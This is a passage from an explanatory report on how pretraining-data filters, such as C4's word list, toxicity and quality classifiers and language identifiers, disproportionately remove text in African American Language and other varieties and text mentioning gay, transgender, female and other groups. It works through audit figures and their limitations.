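The other 36% fell in between, so precision would be as high as 39% for a developer who wanted to remove even mildly harmful text. Along with source code and safety data sheets, the classifier also often mislabeled search-engine spam and pages with piracy keywords as severely harmful. Developers would want to keep the source code, but few would mind losing the spam.

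The classifier gave 1.0% of documents its top score. If the audited documents are typical of that group, its false positive rate for severe content was about 1%, the same as in the first worked example. Precision was lower than the 8% in that example because confirmed severe documents were rarer than one in 1,000.

The audit provides less evidence about recall. Of another 1,000 documents that the classifier had scored 3 or 4, Opus rated only three as severe. It lowered the scores of 85% of the 3s and 98% of the 4s. But nobody checked the documents scoring 0 to 2, which were below the project's threshold for harmful text and make up about 95% of the total. If one in 2,000 of those were severe, there would be more severe documents below the threshold than above it, and the top score would have caught only about 31% of all severe documents. The audit also compares one model's scores with another's,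 without human labels to show which were right.

The researchers knew that precision was low and chose a threshold that favoured coverage. They mostly annotated flagged pages instead of deleting them, so a mistake usually just added an unnecessary comment to a harmless page. A mistake does more harm when the filter deletes the page, as it effectively did for one of their comparison models.

### Whose documents does the filter remove?

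An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose the 10 billion documents include 10 million innocent ones in a particular dialect. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter removes 100,000 of them. If the rate for that dialect is 5%, perhaps because the classifier mistakes the dialect's ordinary words for abuse, the filter removes 500,000.

The developer would be unlikely to notice the extra errors. If the rate for everyone else stays at 1%, they raise the overall rate from 1% to 1.004%. Even if the filter removed every document in the dialect, the overall rate would only reach 1.1%. To find the problem, the developer would have to measure the rate for the dialect separately.

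Losses also compound when a page has to pass several filters. Suppose three filters make independent mistakes and each keeps 90% of the dialect's innocent documents. Then 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) survive all three. If each filter keeps 98% of everyone else's innocent documents, 94% of those survive. The gap grows from 8 percentage points after one filter to 21 after three, and the dialect's share of the innocent text falls by almost a quarter.

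Real filters are unlikely to be independent. If all three penalize the same spellings, they will tend to remove the same pages. In the extreme case, where they remove exactly the same pages, 90% of the dialect's documents would survive. In most cases, the share that survives is probably between 90% and the figure for independent filters.

Developers can also combine filters and remove a page only if every filter flags it. This protects innocent text but lowers recall. For example, two independent filters with 90% recall each would together catch 81% of the targets. *Deep Ignorance* tested this approach by passing pages flagged by a word list to a classifier. The word list alone would have removed 8.4% of documents, but with the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, the two together removed 0.94%, because the classifier cleared almost nine out of ten flagged pages. For its main experiments, *Deep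 Ignorance* preferred to remove too much, so it either used the word list alone or lowered the classifier's threshold to about 0.01.

### Does it matter if developers discard most of the crawl anyway?

A reasonable defence of filters with low precision is that a quality filter would remove most of the innocent documents anyway. Only 11.2% of English pages from a raw crawl score above the threshold of DCLM's quality classifier, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). If the 99.9 million innocent documents in the first example were typical web pages, a quality filter like that would have removed all but about 11 million of them.

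Quality filters may be less likely to remove harmful text than other text. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a quality classifier that removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Some of the flags were presumably wrong, but the result suggests that a separate safety filter catches text that a quality filter would keep.

Developers can also usually replace the text that a filter removes. Chen and colleagues started with a larger pool of documents, so their filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering with the word list alone lowered the average score on four general benchmarks only from 56.1% to 55.5%. That seems a small loss compared with having a model that knows more about biological weapons.

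The defence assumes that the lost pages are much like the ones that replace them. This is plausible for a random 1% of the web, but less so for the pages a biology word list removes. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", and any page with two listed terms triggers the filter. Many harmless health pages must contain two, and replacing them with random web pages wouldn't restore the medical information.

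*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, traced useful factual pages that appeared among the top five search results. The final corpus contained 35% of them, the crawl had missed 41%, and the filters had removed the other 24%. The filters therefore removed about four in ten of the useful pages that the developers had collected. One cause was a small classifier that gave low scores to valuable documents. A larger classifier ranked them better, but running it on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The developers now run it only on pages that pass filters that need less compute, and they estimate that the full sequence keeps about 95% of relevant documents.

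Text in a small language variety is even harder to replace. *FineWeb2*'s word list for Nigerian Pidgin was too strict. Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, so few words were distinctive enough for the list, and the filter removed Pidgin pages that contained none of them. The team noticed because it was checking individual languages by hand. It restored pages whose web addresses contained terms such as "pidgin" or "naija", including some from the BBC's Pidgin service. In an English corpus, a developer could have replaced the missing Pidgin with standard English without changing the total number of tokens.

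## Which dialects and language varieties are filtered out?

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* was the first large audit to measure how much text in each variety of English a filter removes. The filter it examined was the list of "bad" words used to build C4.

### C4 with and without its word list

The researchers rebuilt C4 from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, once with all its filters and once with all but the word list. The list's compilers originally wanted to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In C4, it removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for those that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

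The team then used software to score each document for four varieties of English, and assigned it to the variety with the highest score. Removal rates were very different across the four varieties.

| Variety | Share of documents the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American Language (AAL) | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These rates measure only the effect of the word list. Both versions of C4 included only pages that a language identifier had rated at least 99% likely to be English, and excluded every line without closing punctuation. If those rules removed a lot of AAL, the audit couldn't have detected the loss, because the text is missing from both versions.

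### How reliable is the dialect detector?

The software comes from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They used location to match 59.2 million tweets, sent by 2.8 million people in the US in 2013, to census areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 residents. Their model assumes that there are four vocabularies (African American, white, Hispanic and Asian) and that people tend to use each one in proportion to that group's share of the local population. Fitting the model to the tweets shows which words are typical of each vocabulary. For example, "talmbout" (talking about) is about 810 times as probable in the African American vocabulary as in the other three. A text's AAL score is the share of its words that the model attributes to the African American vocabulary.

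On tweets, this works quite well. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that linguists had already associated with AAL pronunciation, and 30 of them were more typical of the African American vocabulary. Known AAL grammatical patterns were also more common among users with high African American scores. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as common among them as among users with high white scores.

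The Hispanic category is much less reliable. Spanish words mostly ended up in the Asian vocabulary, and Blodgett and colleagues were so unsure what either category represented that they built collections of tweets only for the other two. The 32% removal rate for Hispanic-aligned English is therefore weak evidence.

The detector may also work less well on web pages than on tweets, since it uses single words and ignores their order. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics to read 1,054 texts that the detector had flagged in C4. They found features of AAL less often as the detector's score rose.

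| Detector's AAL score | C4 documents | Share in which annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Such a page can consist almost entirely of words that AAL speakers use in tweets, without containing a sentence in any dialect. The annotators also read only pages with an AAL score above 0.5. A page with a lower score can still be labelled AAL if its other three scores are even lower, and these pages make up more than three-quarters of those flagged in C4.

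The 42% removal rate may be an artefact. The word list removes pages containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and the same slur probably raises those pages' AAL scores. The list may also have removed a lot of rap-related spam with explicit titles.

If the annotators are right, though, the measured removal rate is probably too low. They found AAL more often among the flagged pages that the word list removed than among those it kept, so the list removed real AAL at a higher rate than it removed pages falsely flagged as AAL. Deas and colleagues' document counts for the two versions of C4 imply a measured rate of 37%, slightly lower than the original audit's. Neither figure covers AAL that the detector missed, such as a few lines of dialogue in a page of standard English.

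### How much is left in each corpus?

Deas and colleagues ran the same detector over 12 open corpora, using samples for the largest ones. These are some of the results:

| Corpus | Share of documents flagged as AAL | About one document in |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% | 560 |
| Dolma | 0.12% | 800 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% | 850 |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% | 880 |
| C4 | 0.07% | 1,300 |
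| FineWeb | 0.03% | 3,600 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% | 9,000 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | 113,000 |

RedPajama-v2 is a lightly filtered pool of web text that developers are meant to filter further. Its AAL share is the least certain, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and the document counts printed alongside it imply a share of nearly 0.4%. Given the annotators' findings, all of these shares probably include many pages that aren't in AAL.

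Deas and colleagues conclude that AAL is underrepresented compared with US demographics. That is surely true, but the population is a poor baseline because many African Americans don't speak AAL, those who do often write in standard English, and much of the English-language web comes from other countries. Comparing a corpus before and after filtering is more informative.

Only the educational classifier separates FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb, so comparing them gives a fairly clean measure of its effect. The share of pages flagged as AAL after filtering, divided by the share before, is 0.0009 / 0.03, or 0.03. A flagged page was therefore about one-thirtieth as likely as an average page to pass the classifier. Some of the flagged pages were keyword lists that no developer would want, and the classifier would presumably reject song lyrics and chat in any dialect. But a model trained only on FineWeb-Edu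 would be exposed to hardly any AAL.

The AAL that survives filtering isn't very representative either. The annotators found features of AAL in some C4 texts, but judged 51% of those texts unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-generated, and others came from companies imitating AAL on social media ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). Some texts that the detector had flagged as AAL were in other varieties, including Hawaiian Creole. About 12% of the flagged pages in C4 shared a string of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, which are a real part of Black culture but not how people usually talk.

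The annotators also rated about a quarter of the AAL texts in C4 as reinforcing stereotypes. That figure is weak evidence, because they agreed with each other no more often than by chance.

### How a word list changes grammar

C4's word list doesn't target grammar, but filtering with it changed which grammatical features of AAL were most common in the corpus. Deas and colleagues measured this with a classifier that detects 17 constructions. All 17 became rarer after filtering, some much more than others. The zero copula, which leaves out "is" or "are" (as in "he running"), changed the most. It was the most frequently detected construction before filtering and far less prominent afterwards.

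The likely explanation is that dialect features vary with topic and tone. If people leave out "is" (the zero copula) mostly in casual conversation, and also swear more there, a filter that removes swearing will also remove zero copulas. A construction that is equally common in sermons or family histories would be filtered out less often. Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may affect AAL speakers differently depending on their region and class.

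The classifier wasn't designed for web text, and is better at showing trends across large collections than at labelling single pages. Some constructions that are common in speech, including the zero plural ("two dog"), were extremely rare before filtering as well as after, so the word list can't be the main reason they are rare.

### Do newer filters have the same problem?

C4's list is old and crude, so Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters, mostly small classifiers. From RedPajama-v2, they took 235,490 documents that scored at least 0.8 for African American Language (AAL) and the same number that scored at least 0.8 for White Mainstream English. The latter is their term for the variety usually taught as standard in American schools. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language and toxicity filters, gave the AAL documents lower average scores than the White Mainstream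 English ones. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference set.

This is weaker evidence than "13 out of 16" suggests. The experiment compared average scores, so it doesn't show how many pages a developer would lose at any particular threshold. The AAL documents also came from the range of detector scores in which annotators had found AAL in under a third of C4 texts. The share may be even lower in RedPajama-v2, where the researchers found hundreds of thousands of documents with such high scores, compared with only about a thousand in C4. The difference may be because C4's other rules had already removed most of the keyword lists, such as pages of rappers' names and download links, which a filter should give low scores.

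The same problem might explain the Wikipedia exceptions. Wikipedia has a lot of text about musicians, so a classifier trained on it could give high scores to pages full of artists' names, whether or not they contain AAL.

In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues scored transcribed conversations with AAL speakers, hip-hop lyrics and tweets, relying on the detector for only one of the three sources. Eleven of the 16 filters mostly favoured the transcripts over the other two, and 12 favoured tweets over lyrics. Most filters therefore react at least partly to profanity, unusual spelling and format, rather than rejecting everything in AAL. Text length could also affect the scores, as the averages ranged from about 20 tokens for tweets to 441 for lyrics.

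### When dialect counts as abuse

If the people who label a toxicity classifier's training texts misread ordinary AAL as hostile, the classifier learns to treat words typical of AAL as signs of abuse. Deas and colleagues cite research by Maarten Sap and others showing that annotators' prejudices can lead them to label AAL as toxic disproportionately often. A developer can't fix this by raising the classifier's accuracy on the same labels, because the labels contain the mistake.

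Word lists aren't trained, but they produce a similar error. As *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* points out, how offensive a word is depends on who says it and to whom, and a list contains only the words.

However, the amount of AAL that toxicity classifiers have removed from training corpora is unclear. Dolma's own toxicity classifier was one of the filters that gave AAL lower scores in the 16-filter test, yet Dolma has one of the highest shares of AAL in the table. Dolma includes text from forums and social media, which may have made up for what the filter removed.

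### When dialect counts as a foreign language

Language identifiers come early in most pipelines, so pages they reject never reach the other filters. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested four identifiers on 20,000 tweets, half with high African American scores and half with high white scores. One popular open-source tool was more than 99.9% confident that "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" was Danish.

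The gap was large for very short tweets. Twitter's own identifier recognised 54% of African American tweets of up to five words as English, compared with 74% of white ones. For tweets of more than 15 words, three of the tools had gaps of 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, and Twitter's identifier did slightly better on the African American tweets.

Most web pages are much longer than 15 words, so language identification probably removes a fairly small share of AAL pages. But Blodgett and O'Connor counted a tool as correct whenever it rated English the most likely language, while C4 includes only pages rated at least 99% likely to be English. A page in AAL could therefore be correctly identified as English and still be excluded from C4.

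Language identifiers seem to have a larger effect on English from Asia. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used those pages to work out where the sites came from and who ran them. They then scored another page from each site with ten filters, including four language identifiers. To compare the filters, they mostly looked at the effect of removing each filter's lowest-scoring 10% of pages.

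CLD2, the language identifier used for The Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site in Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Part of the gap came from subject matter, because many East Asian sites advertised industrial equipment, and product listings scored badly everywhere. But Asia still had the lowest scores on all four identifiers after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length.

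Lucy and colleagues examined the paragraphs that had been labelled as not English and found two reasons for the label. Some were English paragraphs full of local names and products. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or offered a translation. An identifier that gives one score to a whole page can reject good English because there is Chinese next to it. Their figures probably understate the problem, since they had to exclude pages that a first identifier scored at 0.5 or below for English.

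Classifiers tend to make the opposite mistake with creoles and other close relatives of a major language, labelling them as the major language. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for difficult cases of language identification, describes this as one of the most common errors in web corpora. Some sentences are correct in both languages, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") in Czech and Slovak. The overlap with English that caused problems for FineWeb2's word list also makes Nigerian Pidgin one of the hardest languages to detect at scale, according to *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025).

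Pidgin text mistaken for English is missing from the Pidgin corpus. It goes into the English corpus instead, where a quality classifier then judges it as English prose.

### When the reference set has no dialect in it

A quality classifier can discriminate against a dialect that nobody has labelled as bad. The dialect only has to be rarer in the reference set than on the web, because the classifier's score depends on the ratio of a text's likelihood in the reference set to its likelihood on the web.

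The AAL counts can be used to estimate roughly how often a filter would keep a page in AAL. OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, has served as a reference set for several filters, including The Pile's. About 0.03% of its documents are flagged as AAL, compared with 0.18% of RedPajama-v2, which can stand in for the unfiltered web. The likelihood ratio is therefore about one-sixth. An ideal classifier that scored pages only on whether they were in AAL would give an AAL page 1/7, or 0.14. The Pile's random rule would keep such a page 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a page that was equally common in both collections. Real classifiers also respond to a page's topic and format, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.

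Lucy and colleagues show that a page's topic strongly affects whether a classifier keeps it. They trained versions of GPT-3's classifier on different reference sets and checked which pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring 10%. The version trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 32% of pages from news and media sites, and the version trained on Wikipedia kept 26% of pages from sites about research and universities.

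Filters also favour some occupations over others. With a reference set like GPT-3's, 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites scored in the top 10%, while 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites scored in the bottom 10%. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on average, although the relationship was weak. Using more trade vocabulary raised scores in occupations that a filter already favoured, but not in those with the lowest scores.

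Lucy and colleagues found that individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages on all the filters, and on nearly all of them even when the pages covered the same topic. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. The result suggests that filters don't simply prefer polished, professional prose. Organisations' pages were also shorter and more repetitive. In the school newspapers that Gururangan and colleagues studied, by contrast, first-person writing scored worse. People who set up a website with an "about" page may well write more formally than people who tweet, so the result for individuals' pages is weak evidence about how filters treat AAL.

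### Filters or sources?

Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the amount of African American Language (AAL) in a corpus more than filtering does. Most of the filters they tested scored transcribed conversations relatively well, but few such transcripts exist online. Only about 5% of the AAL pages in C4 came from websites on a list of roughly 99,000 popular ones, and most of those pages were from entertainment sites. Removing the filters would mainly bring back lyrics, social media posts and spam.

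African American Language (AAL) seems to be rare in web datasets because their sources contain little of it, and strict filtering then removes most of what is there. Even without its word list, C4 would contain AAL in only about one document in 880. RedPajama-v2 is filtered much more lightly, but the published estimate is still below one in 500. The share in FineWeb-Edu, which is strictly filtered, is about 200 times smaller than in RedPajama-v2.

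The evidence on other varieties often doesn't show whether an imbalance comes from filtering or from the web itself. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared American and British forms of 1,813 words in six corpora. American spellings made up 75% of the total in C4 and 77% in RefinedWeb, but also 73% in Wikipedia. The paper didn't compare these corpora with the crawl before filtering, so the imbalance may already have existed on the web.

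In a sample from C4, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found only 3.4% as many pages hosted in India as in the US, and 0.03% as many hosted in Nigeria, although both India and Nigeria have tens of millions of English speakers. Many Nigerian sites are probably hosted abroad, and these figures don't measure how many pages the filters removed.

Each filter's effect on AAL can be estimated roughly. Language identification removes a few per cent of longer AAL tweets, the word list removed about two-fifths of the pages flagged as AAL from C4, and the educational classifier cut AAL's remaining share by a factor of 30. These figures come from different texts and years, but they suggest that a developer who wants to keep more AAL should start with the quality classifier. Deas and colleagues would also involve AAL speakers in choosing the sources. They warn that scraping more AAL without its speakers'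 consent could put people's privacy at risk and give models more caricatures to learn from.

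## What happens to text that mentions women, gay and transgender people and other groups?

A filter can penalise text for the people it mentions as well as for the dialect it is written in. It may exclude an article about same-sex marriage written in standard English because some of the words needed to discuss the subject are also common in pornography and insults.

### How identity words become signs of harm

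Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, found that early versions of its own toxicity classifier gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined the classifier, which was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labelled a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

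The cause was in the training comments, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. By Bayes' rule, a comment containing "gay" was six times as likely as an average comment to be toxic. In a test set drawn from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic. The last column below gives this estimate for other words. The estimates are rough for the rarest words because the published frequencies are rounded.

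| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of comments with the word that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

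When most of the training comments containing "gay" are insults, a classifier can reduce its errors by treating the word as evidence of an insult. There were too few ordinary statements containing the word for the classifier to learn to tell them from the insults. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a short, harmless sentence containing "gay" shared two features with them.

Slides from a 2019 talk on Jigsaw's work, hosted by the conference organiser Data Council, give more examples. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" scored 0.52. Researchers have used 0.8 as a threshold for removing text, which would remove the sentence about the film festival.

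As with dialect, some of the bias is in the labels. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared ratings from LGBTQ people, African Americans and a control group. Four-fifths of the control raters labelled "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. This is one of a few striking examples, so it doesn't show how often such disagreements happen.

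### Can developers fix the classifier?

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding harmless text. They took 4,620 passages containing the affected words from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that each word had a normal share of harmless examples at every length. They didn't pay anyone to label the passages, but in a check of 1,000 examples, 99.5% were harmless.

The test set contained 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates such as "I hate all [group]" and "[group] people are just like everyone else". AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding random Wikipedia text lowered it to 0.946. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. AUC on the whole set averages over many words, so this small gain can understate the improvement for the worst-affected ones.

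Perspective's developers used the same technique on the real product. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared the first and sixth versions of its toxicity model, and found that the bias around words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual" had shrunk but not disappeared. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used Perspective to score text that a language model had generated. "Gay" appeared in 4.1% of the flagged outputs and 0.7% of all outputs, again a ratio of about six. One of the researchers read 50 outputs and judged 34% of them toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear.

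The problem persists in commercial moderation services, which check what users post. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that all the services it audited flagged too much speech about Black, LGBTQIA+, Muslim and Jewish people, and that their models relied heavily on identity words.

Corpus builders have reused Jigsaw's labelled comments to train their own classifiers, including the "hate" and "not safe for work" classifiers described in *Dolma* (2024). The classifier in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining corpora, was trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples and was meant to match Perspective's performance. Some of those examples came from a later collection that Jigsaw released for work on this bias, so this classifier may be less affected.

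### What C4's word list removed

Word lists aren't trained on labelled comments, but a harmless page about gay people can easily contain a word from C4's list, which includes "sex", "porn" and a slur for gay men. The phrase "same-sex marriage" presumably matches "sex".

The list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. Its compilers call the choice of words subjective and say they asked themselves, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That question makes sense for a search box, because people can still type a word that the software doesn't suggest, but C4's builders used the list to remove whole pages.

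*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* measured the effect on 22 sets of identity terms covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The measure was pointwise mutual information, which here equals

log (share of pages with the term that the list removed / share of all pages that the list removed).

A term scores zero if the list removes pages containing it at the average rate of 8%, and above zero if it removes them more often. "Lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual" scored highest, well above terms for race and ethnicity. The presence of "heterosexual" suggests that the list mostly removes pages for discussing sex, rather than for mentioning gay people in particular.

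The researchers then read a random sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-sexual or inoffensive, including some about same-sex marriage and dating. Even if they read 50 pages for each word, sampling error alone means the true share could plausibly be about 13 to 35% for "lesbian" and 24 to 50% for "gay".

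By the same judgement, the list was right to remove most of these pages, though it was wrong about a substantial minority. It may have been more accurate here than elsewhere. When the researchers sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, the largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the pages. Other clusters covered medicine, religion, gaming, law and infant care. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a page can be offensive without being sexual, and clustering is a cruder measure than reading. The list removed pages that mentioned gay people unusually often, but there is no sign that an unusual share of those removals were mistakes.

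### Do filters remove women more often than men?

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted named people instead of identity words. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They used software to find the personal names in each document and look them up on Wikipedia, then found each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia. They sorted the people into Western men, Western women, "post-colonial" men and "post-colonial" women. "Post-colonial" roughly means people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

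An average sample contained 128,000 mentions. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that seven filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (list of hateful terms) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
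| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference set | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, pages linked from Reddit as reference set | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically make women more underrepresented. C4's list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, and two of the toxicity classifiers removed them two to four times as often, but Perspective removed both at nearly the same rate.

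Most of the gender imbalance existed before any filtering, when women made up 21.5% of all mentions. The table implies that C4's list would lower this to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based quality classifier would raise it to 24.7%. The classifier removes far more text than the list, and a larger proportion of the mentions of men than of women. Using both filters would probably leave fewer mentions of women than the crawl had, but a larger share.

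The words that triggered the lists most often show how crude they are. For C4's list, the top five were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" is also a man's name, so the list probably removes some sentences about politicians and actors called Dick. That would make the gap between men and women look smaller than it would be for sexual text alone. Hatebase's top five included "slave", "of white" and "married to", so the list would remove a sentence stating that Marie Curie was married to Pierre Curie.

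Occupations help explain why women lose more mentions. The men whom the filters removed most had much the same jobs as men in the samples generally, such as actor, writer and politician. Among Western women, the occupation that the filters removed most was "pornographic actor", which wasn't among their five most common occupations before filtering. For post-colonial women, "model" appeared in the top five only after filtering. Part of the gap, then, arises because the web mentions women in sexual contexts more often than it mentions men in them.

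The experiment covers only people with a Wikipedia page, a group in which men and Westerners are overrepresented, so it doesn't measure what happens to text about "a lesbian couple" or "my transgender daughter". It also removed only the sentence in which a listed word appeared, while C4's builders discarded the whole page, so real losses from the list would be larger.

### What do the rates for transgender mentions mean?

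A later audit by some of the same people, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), added words for gender identities and nationalities. The team ran four filters on sentences from the same Common Crawl snapshot. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a released chatbot's inputs and outputs for unsafe content.

| Sentences mentioning | C4's word list | Hatebase | Dolma's classifier | Guardrails (lowest to highest) |
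|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5 to 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1 to 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4 to 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1 to 56.5% |

The fourth filter, HateBERT, flagged almost none of the text that mentioned any of these groups. Of the other three, only C4's word list flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people.

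Stranisci and colleagues calculated the rates in the table only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The 76.8% for C4's list is therefore closer to the list's share of the flagged transgender mentions than to the share of all web sentences about transgender people that it removes. The earlier experiment offers a check on this reading, because the same list removed only 2 to 4% of mentions of named people from the same snapshot.

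Because these rates count only flagged sentences, the group with the higher rate can lose a smaller share of all its sentences to the word list. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters together flag 100 sentences about the first group, 77 of them through the word list, and 200 about the second, 97 of them through the word list. The list therefore accounts for 77% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 48.5% of those about the second, similar to the published rates. But it removes 7.7% of all sentences about the first group and 9.7% of those about the second.

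It is also somewhat unclear which set of sentences the rates are percentages of. The paper describes 72,659 flagged sentences and 257,210 unflagged ones, which add up to 329,869, but it gives the total as 308,308. The four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%. If every sentence in the set had set off at least one filter, they would add up to at least 100%.

The guardrails offer some independent support, because they played no part in selecting the sentences and still flagged the transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as the cisgender ones. The several systems that responded to this difference may share a bias against the words, or more of the sentences mentioning transgender people may have been sexual.

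### Why 99.3% for Central America?

The audit's most extreme result was for Central Americans, a group that includes Mexicans in the United Nations scheme the researchers used. C4's word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned them, and the three guardrails flagged 95.9%, 98.7% and 65.9%. Stranisci and colleagues treat this as evidence that the systems erase Central American content, and warn of geographical bias in what models write. They don't explain how a rate of 99.3% could arise.

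Nearly all of these sentences must have contained a listed word, because the filter used a fixed list, which can't learn to associate "Guatemalan" with abuse as a toxicity classifier could. Prejudice in the filter is therefore an unlikely explanation in this case.

The way the researchers selected the sentences partly explains how often the word list flagged Central American mentions. The other three filters flagged 8.1%, 0.4% and 0.2% of these mentions. If the set contained only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the word list must have flagged at least the remaining 91.3%, regardless of their content.

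But the guardrails also had high rates, which suggests that the sentences really were sexual or otherwise unsafe. The most likely explanation is repetition, since a few pornographic or escort sites that paste the same phrases onto thousands of pages, with a nationality in each, could supply most of a small group's sentences. The paper doesn't mention removing duplicates or give the group's size, although a rate of 0.2% implies at least 400 sentences. The low rate for Dolma's classifier also fits this explanation if the researchers ran the "hate" version, which Dolma's builders trained to treat merely obscene comments as harmless. East Asian mentions, with a rate of 82.2% on the word list, may be a milder case of the same repetition.

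This is a guess, and reading a few dozen of the sentences would probably show whether it is right. Until someone does, the 99.3% figure is better evidence about one batch of web pages than about how filters treat Central Americans.

### What would people have kept?

To check the systems' decisions, Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students interning with the team to read 500 sentences and decide whether they would remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. The systems flagged one sentence that praised the characters in a story, among them a "baby dyke" and a Black drag queen. Dolma's classifier flagged a description of how a doctor examines a wart.

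Subtracting 88.5% from 100% doesn't give the filters' precision, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. When two systems disagree, at least one is wrong, so this sample contains more mistakes than a random sample of flagged text would. It also gives less weight to pornography that every system recognises, which may be a large part of what filters remove from a real crawl.

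The two students also disagreed with each other quite often. They gave the same answer on 85% of the sentences, but both wanted to keep most of them, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. If both students removed about equally many sentences, these figures imply that both wanted to remove about 9% of the sample and at least one wanted to remove about 24%. The share of text that people would keep therefore depends a good deal on how one counts the sentences they disagreed on. The researchers describe the annotation as a first pass.

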